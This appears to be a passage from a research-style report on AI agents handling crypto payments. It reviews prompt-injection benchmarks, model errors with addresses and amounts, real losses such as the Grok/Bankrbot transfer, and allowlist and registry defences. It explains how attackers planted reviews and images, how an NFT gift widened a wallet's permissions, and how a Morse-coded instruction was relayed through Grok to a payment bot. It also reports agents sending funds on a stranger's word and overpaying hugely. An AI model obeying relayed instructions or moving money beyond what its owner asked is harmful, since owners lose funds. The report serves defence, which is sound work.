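Wang and colleagues also tested whether agents notice contradictions. When a malicious review came with a star rating that contradicted its text, the attack's success rate fell from 55.56% to 19.44% with GPT-5 but stayed at 86.11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A real attacker would make the rating and text agree, since the person who writes a review also chooses its rating. Comparing an invoice with the email it came in is a weak check for the same reason, because one sender can write both.

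In a smaller experiment, the researchers changed only a product's picture, adding false promotional claims. This is closer to planting a false claim than to giving the agent an instruction. Agents had chosen that product 10% of the time, and they chose it 76.67% of the time with the new picture and no ratings shown.

Stronger models resisted attacks more in CrAIBench, but StakeBench gives a reason to doubt that these rates will fall as agents improve. An attack on BrowserUse succeeded 70.8% of the time when the agent started from the shop's home page, and 97.2% when the researchers took it directly to the planted text. The difference seems to come from runs in which the agent went wrong before reaching the planted text, and a more capable agent would reach it more often.

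### Mistakes with no attacker

Kumar, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested models that nobody was trying to deceive. In *DeFiFlowBench*, they asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 mini to turn ordinary requests into trading workflows, then ran the resulting trades on a small simulated exchange.

The main danger was price impact. A large order uses up the best prices on offer, so the trader gets a worse price for the rest. Traders often set a minimum amount they will accept, based on a price quote. But the quote already includes the order's price impact, so the minimum protects only against later changes in price. The researchers called a trade unsafe if its price impact was more than 5%. They tried three ways of prompting each model (a plain request, one with added constraints and one with a worked example) on 87 requests. Each combination of model and prompting method produced 14 to 19 unsafe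 trades, about a third of the cases with a clear outcome.

Telling the models explicitly to make the workflow safe removed the unsafe trades. Even so, only 33% of Gemini's workflows and 7% of GPT's had all the required steps, settings and protections.

DeFiFlowBench measures trade settings, and its simulated exchange can't run transfers between chains, so none of these figures is an error rate for addresses. Kumar and colleagues did remove an essential detail from some requests to see whether the models would make one up. They recorded no case where a model did, though the whole set of altered requests had only 34 pairs. When a bridge transfer has no recipient, their repair program, Koan-Safe, fills in the user's own address. In the invoice example, that would send the USDC to the company's own account on Base. The supplier wouldn't get paid, but the company could normally get the money back.

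*Intent2Tx* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on requests drawn from 300 days of real Ethereum activity, of which 29,921 needed a single step and 1,575 needed several. Larger models, and models that could look up reference material, filled in transaction details more precisely, but the models still struggled with multi-step plans and with cases unlike those they had seen. Both weaknesses are relevant to payments, because a cross-chain payment takes several steps and a new supplier's address is unfamiliar.

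An agent can also pick an acceptable recipient but get the amount wrong. One agent sent a stranger about 52 million tokens after he had asked for roughly $320. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) classifies the incident as reported error.

### Miscopied and invented addresses

Suppose a model copies each character of an address correctly 99.99% of the time, and that errors are independent. The chance of getting all 40 characters right is 0.9999^40, or about 99.6%, so about one address in 250 would be wrong. The 99.99% figure is made up, and real errors may well cluster, but the calculation shows why a model that almost never miscopies a character could still be unsafe for a business that makes thousands of payments.

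Nobody seems to have published how often models choose the wrong destination. The nearest measurement is in *Copying Under Repetition* (2026), which tests how well language models copy strings of 30 to 3,000 characters exactly. The Qwen3.5 model returned nothing in 112 trials, all of which used strings with repeated characters rather than random ones. That is mildly reassuring for addresses, which look random, but calldata contains long runs of zeros as padding, which is another reason to let ordinary software encode it. An empty answer is also less harmful than an incorrect copy, since it produces no payment.

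Models may also invent an address. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested five models on a different task, recovering network addresses hidden in deliberately obscured code. The invented answers it lists include 206 correctly formatted IP addresses, and the errors followed patterns rather than being random. The count doesn't indicate how often models invent wallet addresses, because the task was designed to be hard and IP addresses are much shorter and more familiar. But the results show that a model may supply a plausible value when it can't find the real one.

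An invented wallet address would almost certainly belong to nobody, so money sent to it would be stuck there, as happened with the apparent typing errors that Tsuchiya and colleagues found.

### What went wrong in a working wallet

Benchmarks leave out much of what surrounds a model in practice. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) reports on a wallet in daily use that a language model operates for the user. Yin works for the company that built the wallet.

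He describes every balance by four coordinates: the wallet (the secret phrase from which its keys derive), the chain, the address, and the protocol, which includes the token. A transaction changes some of these coordinates. For example, depositing all of a user's USDC on the exchange Hyperliquid changes the chain, address and protocol but not the wallet. The wallet is included because people often have several, and if the agent picks the wrong one, the user may see only an error about insufficient funds.

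Some requests don't determine the coordinates. Yin gives the example of a user who asks to move their stablecoins "somewhere safer" without saying which coins or where to, and argues that the agent should ask. Ordinary benchmarks tend to reward a plausible guess and mark a question as a failure, but asking is better than guessing when the action can't be undone.

The wallet shows the user the chosen transaction before it derives a signing key. Yin then proves what he calls execution fidelity:

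real(σ) ∈ {∅, {τₚ}}

In a session σ, either no transaction happens or only the previewed transaction τₚ happens, once. The proof relies on seven rules, including a fresh balance check before signing and a ban on retrying until the agent has confirmed that the first attempt didn't go through. It assumes that the code is correct, the keys are safe and the network's servers are honest.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the previewed transaction is the one the user wanted. If the model puts an attacker's address in the preview and the user approves it, the wallet sends the money there exactly once, which satisfies the theorem. When no user is present, the system checks only whether the agent has permission for that type of action. Yin admits that an agent allowed to make transfers could turn "send one unit" into a transfer of ten and still pass this check.

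The wallet made 108 real transactions and exchange operations across eight chains after it went into use on 7 April 2026, including 27 bridge transfers and 12 ordinary transfers. Yin recorded nine kinds of failure while building and running it:

| Failure | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Phantom success | A server returned a transaction number, but the transaction never reached the network |
| Phantom failure | A transaction went through after the software had stopped checking for it |
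| Bypassed preview | The software read the word "false" as true, so an unconfirmed request counted as confirmed |
| Wrong wallet | The agent chose a wallet without the necessary funds |
| No route | No single bridge could make the transfer |
| Outdated balance | A stored balance lagged behind the blockchain |
| Stale context | The agent repeated an old conclusion after the facts had changed |
| Half-completed order | An exchange cancelled an order but didn't place its replacement |
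| Duplicate request | An outside service delivered the same request twice |

Most of these are faults in the software and services around the model. None is a payment to a stranger's address, but that isn't strong evidence of safety, because the wallets were the operator's own, there were few transfers, and there is no sign that anyone was trying to plant an address.

One of the failures cost money. On 30 April, an agent that swapped 200 USDT for bitcoin every day got a report that its swap had failed. It tried again, and both swaps went through, three minutes apart, so the user swapped 400 USDT instead of 200. A check on the destination wouldn't have caught this, because the second transaction was addressed as correctly as the first.

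### Why one model's score isn't enough

Yin also wrote 60 prompts designed to provoke these failures. He ran them on four models, with his safety layer and with a simple agent loop that had the same tools:

| Model | Passed without the layer | Passed with the layer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10.2% | 81.7% | 71.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7-highspeed | 10.0% | 86.7% | 76.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 56.7% | 60.0% | 3.3 |
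| GPT-5 nano | 31.7% | 36.8% (19 cases) | 5.1 |

The layer added about 74 points on average for Claude and MiniMax, and about 3 for Gemini. Many GPT-5 nano sessions ran out of time, leaving too little data for a usable result.

A safety layer can only prevent mistakes that the model would otherwise make. Without the layer, Gemini declined to use the tools that move money on 46 of the 60 prompts, so the layer had less to prevent. Its measured benefit therefore depends on the model tested. The gain was 77 points on MiniMax, but a test on Gemini alone could have made the layer look nearly useless. For this reason, Yin says that single-model evaluations of safety layers are close to unfalsifiable.

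With the layer on, Gemini passed fewer cases than Claude or MiniMax, so the results don't establish that it was the safest choice. Most of the prompts were traps of some kind, and the scoring counts a refusal or a request for clarification as a pass whenever the transaction shouldn't go ahead. The score doesn't measure how well a model would pay genuine invoices, which a treasury agent also has to do.

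In the runs without the layer, Yin recorded only whether the model's first response asked to move money. He didn't carry out the request or let the model reconsider, so the 74 points don't measure losses prevented either. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the four models under test, classified the responses, and a fixed rule then adjusted the scores. Yin hasn't released the prompts or the results, so nobody else can check them yet.

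Still, the other studies also suggest that results depend on the model and the agent software. In CrAIBench, the security prompt cut the success rate of attacks that planted text in tool outputs from 75% to 13% on Claude Sonnet 3.5, but only from 59% to 58% on GPT-4o mini. In StakeBench, replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the attackers' success rate by 27 points on NanoBrowser and by less than one point on BrowserUse. So a claim that a defence stops most wrong payments needs to name the model and the agent software, and give the error rate without the defence. A company that switches its treasury agent to a cheaper model can't assume the old result still applies.

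## Incidents in which agents sent funds to the wrong place

Real losses are harder to study than benchmark results because owners have little reason to publicise them. Four cases between March 2025 and May 2026 became public, although in one of them it is unclear whether an agent chose the destination. In the best-documented case, on 4 May 2026, a trading bot called Bankrbot sent a stranger 3 billion tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

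### How Grok came to own a wallet

Bankr lets people trade, transfer and create tokens by writing ordinary sentences, often in public posts on X that tag its bot. Any X account that interacts with the bot automatically gets a wallet on Base, as Yellow's *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* explains. Grok also has an X account and replies publicly to people who ask it things.

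In March 2025 an X user asked Grok to suggest a name for a new token. According to Coinlive's *Bankrbot blocks Grok after it accidentally launches 17 memecoins*, Grok suggested DebtReliefBot (DRB) and Bankrbot created the token, whose total market value peaked at more than $40 million. Bankrbot created another 16 tokens in the same way. Trading fees from the tokens went to Grok's wallet and soon exceeded $500,000, according to CoinGlass' *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X*.

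Bankr's founder, who goes by Deployer, then made Bankrbot ignore Grok on X, though the wallet remained. ForkLog reported that he did this because nobody had designed Grok to manage a wallet or protect its funds.

BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports Bankr's later statement that nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet and that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the wallet. Bankr also said that it didn't hold the keys, though its software could evidently get a transaction signed. Because Grok's account publishes replies to strangers, a stranger who got Grok to post the right sentence could initiate a transaction without the account's password.

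### The transfer of 4 May 2026

John writes in *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* that Grok's wallet could make only limited transfers by default. The attacker sent it a Bankr Club Membership NFT, a unique token that works like a membership card. Citing a post on X, John says the NFT unlocked all of Bankr's tools, including transfers without manual approval.

CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) says instead that the attacker "identified" a membership token in the wallet. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) and BeInCrypto agree with John that the token was a gift. If they are right, Bankr's design had a serious flaw before either model read anything. Anyone can send a token to a public address, so if holding a token widens a wallet's permissions, a stranger can widen them.

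The attacker then posted a message to Grok with a payment instruction disguised in Morse code. Grok decoded it and replied in plain English, tagging Bankrbot and asking it to send the tokens. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order and made the transfer.

The attacker deleted the original message, and nobody seems to have kept a copy. CryptoSlate reconstructed the sequence from other posts from around that time, so the use of Morse code is less certain than the payment. John mentions Morse code only as one of the disguises attackers have used in similar cases.

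The disguise might have got the message past a filter on Grok's side. Bankrbot received the request already decoded, from the account that controlled the wallet. A stranger had supplied the recipient's address, but once Grok repeated it, the address looked like part of the owner's instruction. Grok was translating a puzzle, an ordinary task for a chatbot, and didn't have to make a decision about money.

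This is an extreme form of the fault described earlier. The attacker supplied the recipient, the token and the amount, whereas the invoice example involved redirecting a genuine payment.

The payment is the most certain part of the incident because anyone can look it up on the blockchain. John gives the transaction's identifier and block number, 45543997. The record proves that 3 billion DRB went from Grok's wallet to the attacker's address, but it can't show why Bankrbot sent them.

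### What the tokens were worth and how much came back

The reports give the same number of tokens but different values for them. CryptoSlate gives roughly $155,000 to $200,000, John about $174,000, the AI Incident Database about $200,000, and the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* $150,000 to $200,000.

Totals can easily vary this much when a token is very cheap. At John's figure, one DRB was worth about 0.006 cents, and a price change of a thousandth of a cent would alter the total by $30,000. The attacker moved the tokens through a bridge to a second wallet and sold them almost immediately. Selling so many at once may have brought in less than their market value.

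Deployer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the other 20% with the DRB community. CryptoSlate cites reports that the attacker was keeping some DRB as an informal bug bounty (a reward for finding a security flaw). At John's valuation, 20% would be about $35,000.

A group called the DRB Task Force rejected this description, telling BeInCrypto that the case was outright theft and that the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community obtained his personal details. If so, the money came back because the community could identify the thief, which an owner can't count on.

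### The safeguard that Bankr lost

Deployer also said that Bankrbot obeyed Grok because Bankr had rewritten the agent and left out a fixed rule to ignore Grok's replies. The rule was meant to stop anyone from using one language model to pass a prompt injection to another. It was presumably the block from 2025, although the reason he gave at the time was that Grok wasn't fit to look after money.

The new version lacked the safeguard, so the attacker didn't have to defeat it. A simple automated test before release, in which Grok's account asks for a transfer and Bankrbot must refuse, would have revealed the problem.

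Bankr has since added a stronger block on Grok's account, which should stop a repeat of the same attack. But the block covers only that account, so any other chatbot that has a Bankr wallet and repeats strangers' words in public could still be vulnerable.

Bankr also pointed owners to three optional controls, which BeInCrypto describes as new and CryptoSlate as already available. Owners can restrict which IP addresses may use an API key (a credential that lets software give Bankr orders), restrict what each key can do, and turn off orders sent through X replies. The first two wouldn't have helped on 4 May, because the order came through a public post. The third would have stopped it, but someone had to turn it on, and nobody at xAI was running the wallet.

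Recipient allowlists, which CryptoSlate found in Bankr's access-control documentation, have the same problem. They are optional, so they do little to protect a wallet that the service created automatically for someone who never asked for it.

CryptoSlate also suggests checks on Grok's side, such as decoding disguised text before publishing a reply and removing apparent commands to other tools. These might help, but xAI would have to anticipate every outside product that could treat a Grok reply as a command. Bankr was better placed to check because it knew the next step was a payment.

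The evidence for this case is strong overall, because the transaction is public and Bankr has admitted the fault. But the number of news stories makes it look stronger than it is, because not all of them are independent. For example, The Insider's detailed Russian-language account relays CryptoSlate's reporting, including the claim that the attacker found the membership token in the wallet.

### The breach of 14 wallets on 19 May 2026

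Fifteen days later, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its users' wallets. It stopped all swaps, transfers and token launches and promised to repay the losses. Many reports treat this as the same kind of attack as the one on Grok's wallet, and some mix the details of the two, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

Even the size of the loss is uncertain:

| Figure | Where it appears | What it seems to measure |
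|---|---|---|
| About $150,000 | Yellow, AMBCrypto | The total from all 14 wallets |
| Up to $150,000 | Bitcoinist | The loss from a single wallet, as reported by users |
| $170,000 or more | The Merkle, QuillAudits | The total from all 14 wallets |
| $440,000 | SlowMist | The total, though Bitcoinist gives the same figure for the balance of three addresses linked to the attacker |

AMBCrypto's *Bankr attack raises alarm after hackers access 14 crypto wallets* (2026) gives $150,000 as the losses that Bankr had promised to repay. But Bitcoinist (2026) says that some users reported losing that much from one wallet, and that nobody had confirmed the total. One victim's loss may therefore have been misreported as the total. The $440,000 figure may be too high, because the attacker's addresses could also have held money from elsewhere. The Merkle (2026) describes its $170,000 figure as a minimum.

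The popular explanation for the breach is prompt injection. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, posted that the attack seemed to target the link between Grok and Bankrbot. SlowMist's attack database lists the case as a prompt injection using "malicious inputs such as Morse code", and news outlets repeated this explanation.

Yu Xian's post, which The Merkle reproduces, quotes the explanation from a reply by Bankrbot, which blamed a "social engineering exploit targeting the trust layer between automated agents". Bankrbot is an automated account, and there is no sign that it had access to the company's investigation. Its answer also fits the theft of 4 May very well, so it may have described the wrong incident. Yu Xian worded his own conclusion cautiously, but the database entry states it as fact.

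There are several reasons to doubt it:

- **The wallets belonged to other people.** Bankr had said that each wallet answers to its own X account. An order from Grok's account should therefore move Grok's money, and the attacker would have needed some further flaw to reach 14 other users.
- **Bankr had already blocked Grok again.** It announced the stronger block after the transfer of 4 May, so the same route should have been closed.
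- **Bankr's advice suggested stolen keys.** It told victims to abandon their wallets, create new ones on a clean device and check their computers and phones for malware. This would make little sense if the only problem were an agent that obeyed the wrong post.
- **One victim saw no sign of a login.** Austen Allred, a technology entrepreneur, lost his ether but not his memecoins (tokens based on jokes or internet trends). Bitcoinist reports that he found no sign of anyone else using his Bankr account, which suggests that the attacker got the private key another way.

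*The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026), from the security company QuillAudits, also treats this as a theft of keys, listing Bankr among six projects that lost money to compromised keys that month. But it gives no evidence, and nobody has publicly explained how an attacker could have got 14 users' keys at once. Bankr's warnings may also have been precautions, sent before it knew the cause.

Bankr promised updates but doesn't seem to have published a detailed postmortem. Stolen keys fit the known facts better than a second trick involving Grok, but neither explanation has been confirmed. If the attacker had the keys, no agent chose where the funds went, and the breach is little evidence of how models handle addresses.

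### A donation that emptied the wallet

In February 2026 a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde, which belonged to OpenAI employee Nik Pash, gave all of its memecoins to a stranger on social media who had asked for a donation of roughly $320. This is the transfer of about 52 million tokens mentioned earlier.

The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* values the tokens at $441,000, while John values them at $250,000. By either estimate, the bot sent the stranger at least 780 times what he had asked for.

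The OECD says the bot sent the wrong amount because it misinterpreted the request, while John attributes the mistake to a coding error. The fix depends on the cause, since a better model might not misread a request but would still send the wrong amount if the software around it converted the units incorrectly.

Reports agree on the outline of the event, but there is little evidence for its cause. The OECD summarizes news reports in a description it labels as AI-generated, and John mentions the case only in passing. Neither mentions any money being returned.

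### An attack through the owner's dashboard

In March 2025, AIXBT, a bot that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost about 55 ether, worth around $100,000. According to the OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked*, an intruder got into the dashboard used to control the bot and entered prompts that made it transfer the money. The operators then tightened security and changed their keys.

The attacker acted through the dashboard, where the bot would normally receive its owner's instructions, so a rule to obey only the owner would not have stopped the payment. The failure was in the login or whatever else protected the dashboard. A model that resisted every prompt injection in public text, such as web pages and social posts, could still have made the transfer.

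Even so, a separate limit on payments could have helped if the intruder couldn't change it from the same dashboard. An intruder could add a recipient to any allowlist that the owner can edit from that dashboard. This entry is another AI-generated summary, so the evidence for the loss is reasonable but there is little technical detail.

### Losses that only look like agent errors

Reports of hacked "AI" projects and trading bots are not always evidence about agents. On 2 November 2026, for example, a thief emptied the main wallet of King, an automated bot that profits from price differences on the Solana blockchain. SlowMist describes five plain transfers, completed in 146 seconds and signed with the bot's own private key. The thief took about $856,000, of which two bridges froze about $280,000.

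The entry doesn't mention a language model. The thief signed the payments without going through the bot, so an allowlist in the bot's software would have made no difference, but a wallet that enforces its rules on the blockchain might have blocked the transfers.

Halborn's *Month in Review Top DeFi Hacks of May 2026* (2026) reports that a project called SUPERFORTUNE AI lost much more, $15.18 million, after someone changed the destination of a transfer from a multisig, a wallet that needs several people's signatures. Nothing shows that an agent chose the wrong destination. The incident is closer to the theft from the exchange Bybit, where someone changed the transfer after the recipient was chosen.

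The confirmed agent losses are small compared with cryptocurrency theft overall. QuillAudits counted $51.9 million stolen in 28 breaches in May 2026, and the two Bankr events together come to about 1% of that, even at the highest estimates. These totals are a poor guide to the risk to any one owner, because nobody has published how many agents manage money or how many payments they make.

The known cases also give a distorted picture of where losses happen. The Grok and Lobstar Wilde transfers took place on social media, where outsiders could follow both the conversation and the payment. A company whose agent paid a forged invoice might tell only its bank and its insurer. None of the four cases involves a supplier's invoice, so they can't show how often agents pay forged ones.

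### Whether an allowlist or a cap would have helped

A recipient allowlist would probably have stopped the transfer from Grok's wallet, because the attacker's address would not have been on it. But it would have failed if the gifted membership token, which changed the wallet's permissions, could also have switched the list off.

A cap on amounts would have given less complete protection. CryptoSlate says that a daily or per-payment limit could have reduced or blocked the transfer, depending on how the owner set it. With only a $1,000 per-payment limit, the attacker could have requested $1,000 repeatedly, so the owner would also need a daily limit. EconoTimes' *Bankr Brings Coinbase Portfolio Access and Trading Into Chat* (2026) reports that Bankr now connects to Coinbase's service for AI agents, which lets users set such limits.

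A cap would have suited Lobstar Wilde better than an allowlist. An allowlist would have blocked the transfer, but also every small gift to a stranger. If the owner wanted the bot to make such gifts, a cap of a few hundred dollars would have allowed them and protected the rest of the holding.

The table shows what each control would have done if it had been in place and the attacker couldn't alter it.

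| Case | Who supplied the destination | What accepted it | Loss | Recovery | Allowlist, cap or neither | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXBT, March 2025 | Apparently an intruder using the dashboard | The bot, which received the prompts through its control panel | About 55 ether, or $100,000 | None reported | An allowlist would have stopped it; a cap would have reduced the loss | Moderate for the loss, weak for the details |
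| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | A stranger asking for a donation | The bot, which sent its whole holding | $250,000 to $441,000 | None reported | A cap would have prevented most of the loss; an allowlist would have stopped it but also blocked genuine gifts | Moderate for the transfer, weak for the cause |
| Grok's Bankr wallet, 4 May 2026 | An attacker, through Grok's public reply | Bankrbot, which treated the reply as the owner's order | 3 billion DRB, or $150,000 to $200,000 | 80%, according to Bankr | An allowlist would have stopped it; a cap would have reduced the loss | Strong for the payment and the missing safeguard, moderate for the disguised message |
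| 14 Bankr wallets, 19 May 2026 | The attacker | Unknown: Bankrbot if this was prompt injection, or only the blockchain if the attacker had the keys | $150,000 to $440,000 | Bankr promised full repayment | Neither, if the attacker had the keys and the limits were only in Bankr's software; an allowlist, if this was prompt injection | Strong that a breach occurred, weak for its cause and size |

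## Registries and allowlists: tying a name to a verified address

An allowlist protects an agent's wallet only if it contains the right addresses and an attacker can't add another, and most of the work of using one is ensuring both.

The safest arrangement is for the agent to supply only a payee identifier, such as the supplier's ID in the company's accounts, while ordinary software looks up the address in a registry that the agent can't write to. A forged invoice may still influence which payee the agent picks, but it can't bring a new address into the transaction.

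Giving the model an address book to read is a much weaker safeguard. Pan and colleagues put one in the prompt for every model they tested to keep the comparison fair, which makes sense in a benchmark. But a model managing a treasury would still have to copy the address into its tool call, possibly with an attacker's address a few lines away.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe a stricter design, in which a separate program checks every tool call. In their example, an agent has to email a report to Alice once. The owner's application designates a directory lookup as the only source for her address. The program stores the result and blocks the email if the recipient in the agent's request differs. If a second lookup returns a conflicting address, the program discards the stored one instead of choosing between them. The agent can request calls but can't change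 the rules or the stored values.

A payment system could work the same way, but it would still depend on the directory. If an attacker changed Alice's entry there, the program would enforce the wrong address.

### What an entry contains

A bare address is too little to record. The software also needs to know which chain it is for and what the wallet may do with it. For the 40,000 USDC invoice, two of the entries might look like this, with made-up limits:

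| Field | The supplier | Circle's bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The supplier's ID in the company's accounts | TokenMessengerV2 |
| Chain | Base | Ethereum |
| Address | All 40 digits, as the supplier confirmed them | All 40 digits, from Circle's published list |
| Role | Payee | Approved spender and bridge |
| Permitted functions | None, since the supplier only receives USDC | depositForBurn |
| Code | None, if this is an ordinary account | A hash of the code, plus the current implementation and administrator if the contract is a proxy (explained below) |
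| Limits | 50,000 USDC per payment | An allowance no larger than the payment |
| Approval | Who approved the entry, when, and how they confirmed it | The same, with the date of the last comparison with Circle's list |

Some products already cover several of these fields. Cobo, which offers wallets for agents, keeps a separate allowlist for each chain, so an owner must list the same address again to use it on another chain. An owner can also allow only some of a contract's functions, such as swaps on a router but none of its administrative functions.

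An allowlist entry should tie each address to its chain and function. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, checks these three fields separately. If one policy listed two addresses and two chains, all four combinations would seem to pass, including any that nobody had verified. A separate policy for each payee avoids this. However, the protocol approves a payment if any one policy permits it, so a policy allowing 100 USDC to a certain vendor adds no protection if another allows 50,000 USDC to anyone.

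The role field is easy to leave out. According to Circle, the recipient allowlist on its agent wallets covers both transfers to recipients and approvals for spenders. An agent could therefore approve a listed supplier to withdraw the company's USDC, up to the wallet's limits. It could also send USDC directly to a bridge contract that the owner meant to list only as a spender, where the money might get stuck.

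The approval field lets a reviewer trace a bad payment to the decision that allowed it. Algithami proposes a standard "Policy Decision Record" for this kind of auditing, which different wallets could use to record how they applied their rules.

### Paying the invoice from the registry

With these entries in place, the payment would go as follows:

1. The agent reads the invoice and requests a payment of 40,000 USDC to the supplier's ID. The request contains no address.
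2. The software finds the supplier's payee entry for Base and checks the amount against its limit.
3. It compares the registered address with the one on the invoice. If they differ, it holds the payment and alerts a person.
4. If they match, it looks up the USDC contract and TokenMessengerV2 on Ethereum, and builds the allowance and the bridge call from those entries.

If an invoice gives a different address from the registered one, the software should stop and ask rather than pay the registered address. The supplier may have moved to a new wallet and lost access to the old one, but the invoice isn't good enough evidence to change the registry.

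A registry also doesn't show whether the company owes the money. The model might choose the wrong supplier from the list, or pay a real supplier for goods that never arrived. Companies have to match invoices to orders separately, as they did long before they used agents.

### What the checks on an address prove

Before an address goes into the registry, software can run several checks on it:

| Check | What a pass shows | What remains unknown |
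|---|---|---|
| Address checksum | The address probably contains no typing error | Whose address it is |
| Presence of code | A contract exists at the address on this chain | What the contract does and who controls it |
| Code hash | The code matches the version that someone reviewed | The contract's stored settings, including its owner |
| Proxy implementation and administrator | Which code the proxy runs now, and who can replace it | Whether the administrator will replace it later |
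| Verified source | The published source code compiles to the code at this address | Whether the code is safe and who wrote it |
| Protocol's published deployments | Whoever controls the protocol's website lists this address | Whether someone has tampered with the website |
| Name service | Whoever controls the name has pointed it at this address | Whether the name is the supplier's, and whether the address will change |
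| Token list | The list's maintainers included this token contract | How carefully they checked it |

The checksum uses capital letters. Under a standard called EIP-55, software hashes the lower-case address and uses the hash to decide which letters to capitalise. Each digit has a 6 in 16 chance of being a letter, and a letter has the right case by luck half the time. A random wrong address in mixed case therefore passes with probability

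(10/16 + 6/16 × 1/2)^40 = (13/16)^40 ≈ 0.00025

or about one in 4,000. This makes the checksum a good way to catch a miscopied character. It can't catch an attacker, because the attacker's address has a valid checksum of its own.

Software can easily lose the checksum in an Ethereum address's capitalization. Kova's *AllowlistRule*, part of a software kit for agent wallets, converts addresses to lower case before comparing them, so that capitals don't affect the match. This is sensible when comparing a payment with a list, but when someone types in a new entry, the software should check the capitals before discarding them.

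A code hash is a fingerprint of a contract's code. It is less useful for a proxy, a contract that forwards calls to another contract, called the implementation. The proxy's administrator can switch to a new implementation without changing the proxy's address or code hash. The registry therefore needs to record the implementation and the administrator too, and the software should read both again before each payment.

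Even that leaves a short gap before the transaction executes. In the tests for *Proof-Gated Signing*, one attacker ran an upgradeable trading pool and replaced its code during that gap. A static allowlist prevented 71.4% of the harmful scenarios overall but missed 40 of the 50 in which something changed after the check. Refusing every proxy isn't practical, since USDC is one.

A protocol's published list is usually the best source for its contract addresses. Using a registry can be compatible with Circle's advice against hardcoding USDC addresses if a program regularly compares the registry with Circle's list and reports any difference to a person. The program shouldn't copy changes automatically, because anyone who altered the list, or got the program to read a forged one, could then alter the registry.

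The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) maps readable names to addresses, but whoever controls a name can change its address at any time, and registrations expire. It is safer to look up the name once, when someone approves the allowlist entry, and store the address.

Most of these checks are useful for contracts but do little to identify the supplier. A thief's ordinary account would pass the checksum and would have no code, just like the supplier's.

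### The Wintermute and Optimism loss

Even an address from the right company can be wrong on a particular chain. In 2022 the Optimism Foundation, which supports the second-layer network Optimism, lent 20 million of its OP tokens to the trading firm Wintermute before the token launched. People, not an agent, handled the payment.

Wintermute gave the Foundation the address of a Safe wallet that it controlled on Ethereum. Wintermute had never created that wallet on Optimism, and later called this "a serious error". According to Rekt's *Wintermute*, the Foundation sent test transfers of 1 OP and 1 million OP. Wintermute confirmed that both had arrived, and the Foundation sent the remaining 19 million on 27 May.

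The tests couldn't reveal the problem, because tokens can arrive at an address that nobody controls. Gnosis Safe's *The Loss of 20M OP* points out that the tokens' arrival didn't show that Wintermute could spend them.

An ordinary account's address comes from its private key, so its owner controls that address on every compatible chain. A contract's address depends on how someone created it. An old factory, which is a contract that creates other contracts, had produced Wintermute's Safe. The address followed this formula:

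address = last 20 bytes of hash(factory's address, counter)

The counter rises by one with each contract the factory creates. The formula doesn't include the wallet's owners, so anyone who reached the same counter value on Optimism could create a Safe at Wintermute's address and own it.

An attacker did this by first resubmitting the factory's original signed deployment from Ethereum. Optimism accepted it because the network didn't enforce EIP-155, a rule that ties a signed transaction to one chain. The attacker then created Safes in batches of 162, with themselves as the owner, until one landed on the right address. According to Rekt, this happened on 5 June. Wintermute had discovered its mistake by 30 May but scheduled its recovery for 7 June because it believed nobody else could take the tokens.

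Rekt valued the 20 million OP at about $27.6 million. *Hacker returns about $15 million to Optimism* (Locke, 2022) reports that the attacker gave most of it back by 10 June, and Wintermute promised to cover the rest.

In May, a check for code would have given a clear warning, because the address held a contract on Ethereum but not on Optimism. After 5 June, the same check would have found a contract on both chains. The code hashes might have matched too, because a Safe's code can be the same whoever owns it, so the software would also have had to read the list of owners.

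An ordinary allowlist would have allowed the payment, because the right company had supplied the address and twice confirmed a test. Newer factories can use create2, which includes the new contract's creation code in the address formula. The Foundation advises special care with older wallets that don't use create2. Gnosis Safe also recommends addresses that begin with a short code for the chain, such as "oeth:" for Optimism.

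The treasury agent could have the same problem. If the supplier gave the address of a Safe that exists only on Ethereum, the 40,000 USDC would arrive at an address on Base that the supplier might not control.

### Adding a new payee

The company needs to find out whether the address really comes from the supplier, and whether the supplier can spend from it on that chain. A cautious process would take four steps:

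1. **Confirm through a separate channel.** An employee calls a phone number from the original contract, not from the invoice, and the supplier reads out the chain and the full address.
2. **Test that the supplier controls the address.** The company sends a small payment and asks for part of it back from the same address on the same chain.
3. **Wait.** The entry stays inactive for a couple of days while the company notifies the people who approve payments and its existing contacts at the supplier.
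4. **Start with a low cap.** The company might limit the first payment to 1,000 USDC and raise the limit after the supplier confirms that it arrived.

An outsider suggested the return payment in the forum discussion after the Optimism loss. Wintermute replied that the usual routine is to send a test, wait for confirmation and then send the rest, and that in practice nobody asks for more, but it thought the extra check might be worthwhile for large transfers. A signed message can replace the return payment, but a signature from a smart-contract wallet has to be valid for the wallet on the destination chain.

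The phone call and the test are both necessary. A thief who forges an invoice can return a test payment because he controls the address. A phone call would not have caught Wintermute's mistake, because the company did want the tokens sent to that address.

Because a test payment can attract look-alike addresses, the software should take the address for the main payment from the registry.

The waiting period helps only if someone reads the notices, and nobody seems to have measured how many bad entries it catches. It also delays the first payment, so the company should start the process when it signs the contract with the supplier, not when the invoice falls due. If a supplier changes its address, the company should repeat all four steps, because someone forging an invoice would request the same change.

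### Who can change the list

If the agent can add entries to the list, an attacker only has to get the agent to add an address and then pay it. The payment would pass the check because the address would be on the list.

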